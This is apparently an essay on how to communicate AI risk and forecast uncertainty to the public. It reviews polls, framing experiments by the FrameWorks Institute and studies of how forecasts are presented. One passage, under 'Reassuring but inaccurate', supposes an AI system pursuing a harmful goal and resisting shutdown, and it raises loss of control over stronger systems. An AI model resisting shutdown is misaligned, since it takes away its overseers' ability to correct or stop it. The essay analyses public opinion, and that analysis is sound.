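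Fear of AI is different from the sense that it cannot be steered, since people can be afraid because they think somebody is making bad choices. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes two worried people who illustrate the difference. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president opposed regulation, which implies she thought he could have chosen otherwise. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

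In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference from September 2026. People wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Wanting control suggests that most people have not accepted an uncontrolled future as settled, though it does not show that they think control is achievable.

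### Explaining what people do

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, tested messages about AI on 8,255 people. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing human involvement at every stage, so that people see AI as something they can influence. The institute mainly wanted to improve understanding of bias in AI and build support for regulation.

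Most of the participants (7,867) took part in three online experiments. In the third, 3,379 adults either read one of 14 short messages or went straight to the questions. One group read that people choose and clean the data, design and adjust the system, monitor its results and decide how to use them. Another group also read that these people live in a biased society, so AI reproduces that society's biases. Participants had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds.

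Participants then rated statements such as "AI does not need human input" and "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI" on a seven-point scale. FrameWorks Institute combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, according to its May 2026 methods supplement. Compared with people who had read nothing, those who read the two messages about human involvement agreed less that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.42% and 6.23%. One effect met the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.05), and the other only a looser one (p < 0.10).

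Even if the percentages are points on the 100-point scale, the larger effect is little more than a third of one step on the original seven-point scale. With 14 messages, about one comparison in each set of questions would meet the looser standard by chance. Both messages about human involvement moved answers in the same direction, which supports the result. But one of them told people that "AI doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it", so the questions partly tested whether people had absorbed what they had just read.

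FrameWorks did not ask participants whether AI is inevitable or whether anybody could slow it. In the first experiment, it asked whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI", but its published graphs show no effect on those answers. A person could learn that thousands of engineers work on AI and still think that competition leaves the engineers no choice but to build it.

Better evidence about fatalism comes from conversations. FrameWorks held six online discussions with six people each, and interviewed 100 others before and after they read a message. Some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and spoke of AI as a technology people can control. Campaigners hoped for this change, but the groups were small, there was no comparison group, and participants may have sensed which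 answers the researchers preferred.

### Reassuring but inaccurate

The same conversations support the main objection to these messages. Whether AI is conscious now has little bearing on whether people could lose control of a more capable system later. A chess program can beat its designer without being conscious, and a system that pursued a harmful goal would not need consciousness to resist being shut down. If participants stopped worrying about a takeover because AI isn't conscious, the message did not support their conclusion.

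The FrameWorks Institute defines AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". It says this definition helps correct the idea of AI as an intelligent being that poses an existential threat, and encourages people to see AI as a technology "that humans can control". Yet many AI researchers take the threat seriously, and controlling much stronger systems is an open research problem. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical detail, but defends it as a starting point for discussing social harms such as biased policing. It may work well for that purpose.

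The claims about human involvement have also become less accurate since the experiments, which the supplement dates to between July 2022 and March 2023. A program that flags possible bank fraud does need people to interpret its results, but AI now does all of the coding for some researchers at leading companies. Someone who now partly agrees that "AI can do everything it needs without humans" may be reacting to real progress rather than showing a misconception.

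A message can make people less fatalistic and less accurate at the same time. For example, they might support rules against biased data but see no need for rules about losing control of AI. Communicators could avoid this by keeping to claims that hold whether or not people could control much stronger AI: people decide which systems to fund, train and release; governments can regulate those decisions; and experts disagree about whether such control is possible. No known experiment has tested this combination of claims. A good test would measure what people know about AI as well as whether they think anyone can steer it.

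### Giving people a date

Another approach is to tell people how soon AI might affect them. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that transformative AI would threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. The survey ran in March 2024, and each text described experts' predictions about workers ranging from software engineers to nurses (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

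Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group. The combined group was more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but its policy views were no different.

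When the forecasts were analyzed separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry. UC Merced suggests that it may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. But the result does not establish that the 2060 forecast was more worrying than the 2026 one, because similar effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.16 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also drew on construal-level theory, which links distance to abstract thinking and which Nussbaum and colleagues used to explain confidence in distant forecasts. That theory has since lost support. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, a test run by many laboratories, found limited evidence for it.

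Fatalism may explain why policy views stayed the same, but people may instead have disbelieved the forecasts or already formed their opinions. Menon and Zhang did not ask whether people thought job losses were avoidable. They also gave each group a single forecast year, which leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty and anything that might change the outcome.

### Keeping the uncertainty visible

The table shows four ways to present the same invented forecast.

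| Form | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| Single year | AGI will arrive in 2038 |
| Range | There is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2070, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2038 |
| Several scenarios | AGI arrives in 2030; progress stalls until the 2060s; governments agree on a long delay |
| Conditional | The chance of AGI by 2040 is 60% without an enforced treaty and 25% with one |

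**Ranges** do not seem to reduce trust in forecasters much. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings that the figure might be wrong reduced trust more. The figures were estimates of present facts, so the results may not apply to a forecast about 2040.

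Weather forecasts are a closer comparison to AGI forecasts. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found in 2012 that people deciding whether to treat roads for ice made better decisions, and trusted the forecast more, when they saw the probability of freezing as well as the predicted temperature. But they learned the actual temperature after each decision, and nobody can give people that kind of feedback on AGI forecasts.

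Readers can also misunderstand a range. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2015 that people differ in how they think probability is spread across a range, and that adding a best estimate helps. Someone who reads only "2029 to 2070" and assumes that every year is equally likely will put the halfway point around 2050, 12 years later than the forecaster did. Replacing the numbers with words does not solve this. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took "very likely" in climate reports to mean a much lower probability than the official 90% or more. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words.

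**Several scenarios** can counteract the way a single detailed story makes its outcome seem more probable. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. But Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see. Readers of the three scenarios in the table might therefore move towards a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2030, though the forecaster thinks it much lower. Giving a probability for each scenario should reduce this problem. The scenarios also have to differ on whether and when advanced AI arrives, unlike the two endings of *AI 2027*.

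Conditional forecasts address inevitability most directly, because they estimate what would happen with and without a policy. The nearest experimental evidence comes from health warnings. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages influenced people more when they also described something effective that people could do. But no individual can enforce a treaty on AI the way a smoker can act on health advice. Conditional forecasts can also mislead if the forecaster has little basis for the estimated difference.

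No known experiment has compared all four forms using a forecast about AI. Researchers could give each form to a random group, then ask everyone for the chance of AGI by 2040 with and without an enforced treaty. The best form would bring answers closest to the forecaster's 25% and 60%. If a message persuaded people that a treaty would reduce the chance to zero, it would make them less fatalistic but wrong about the forecast.
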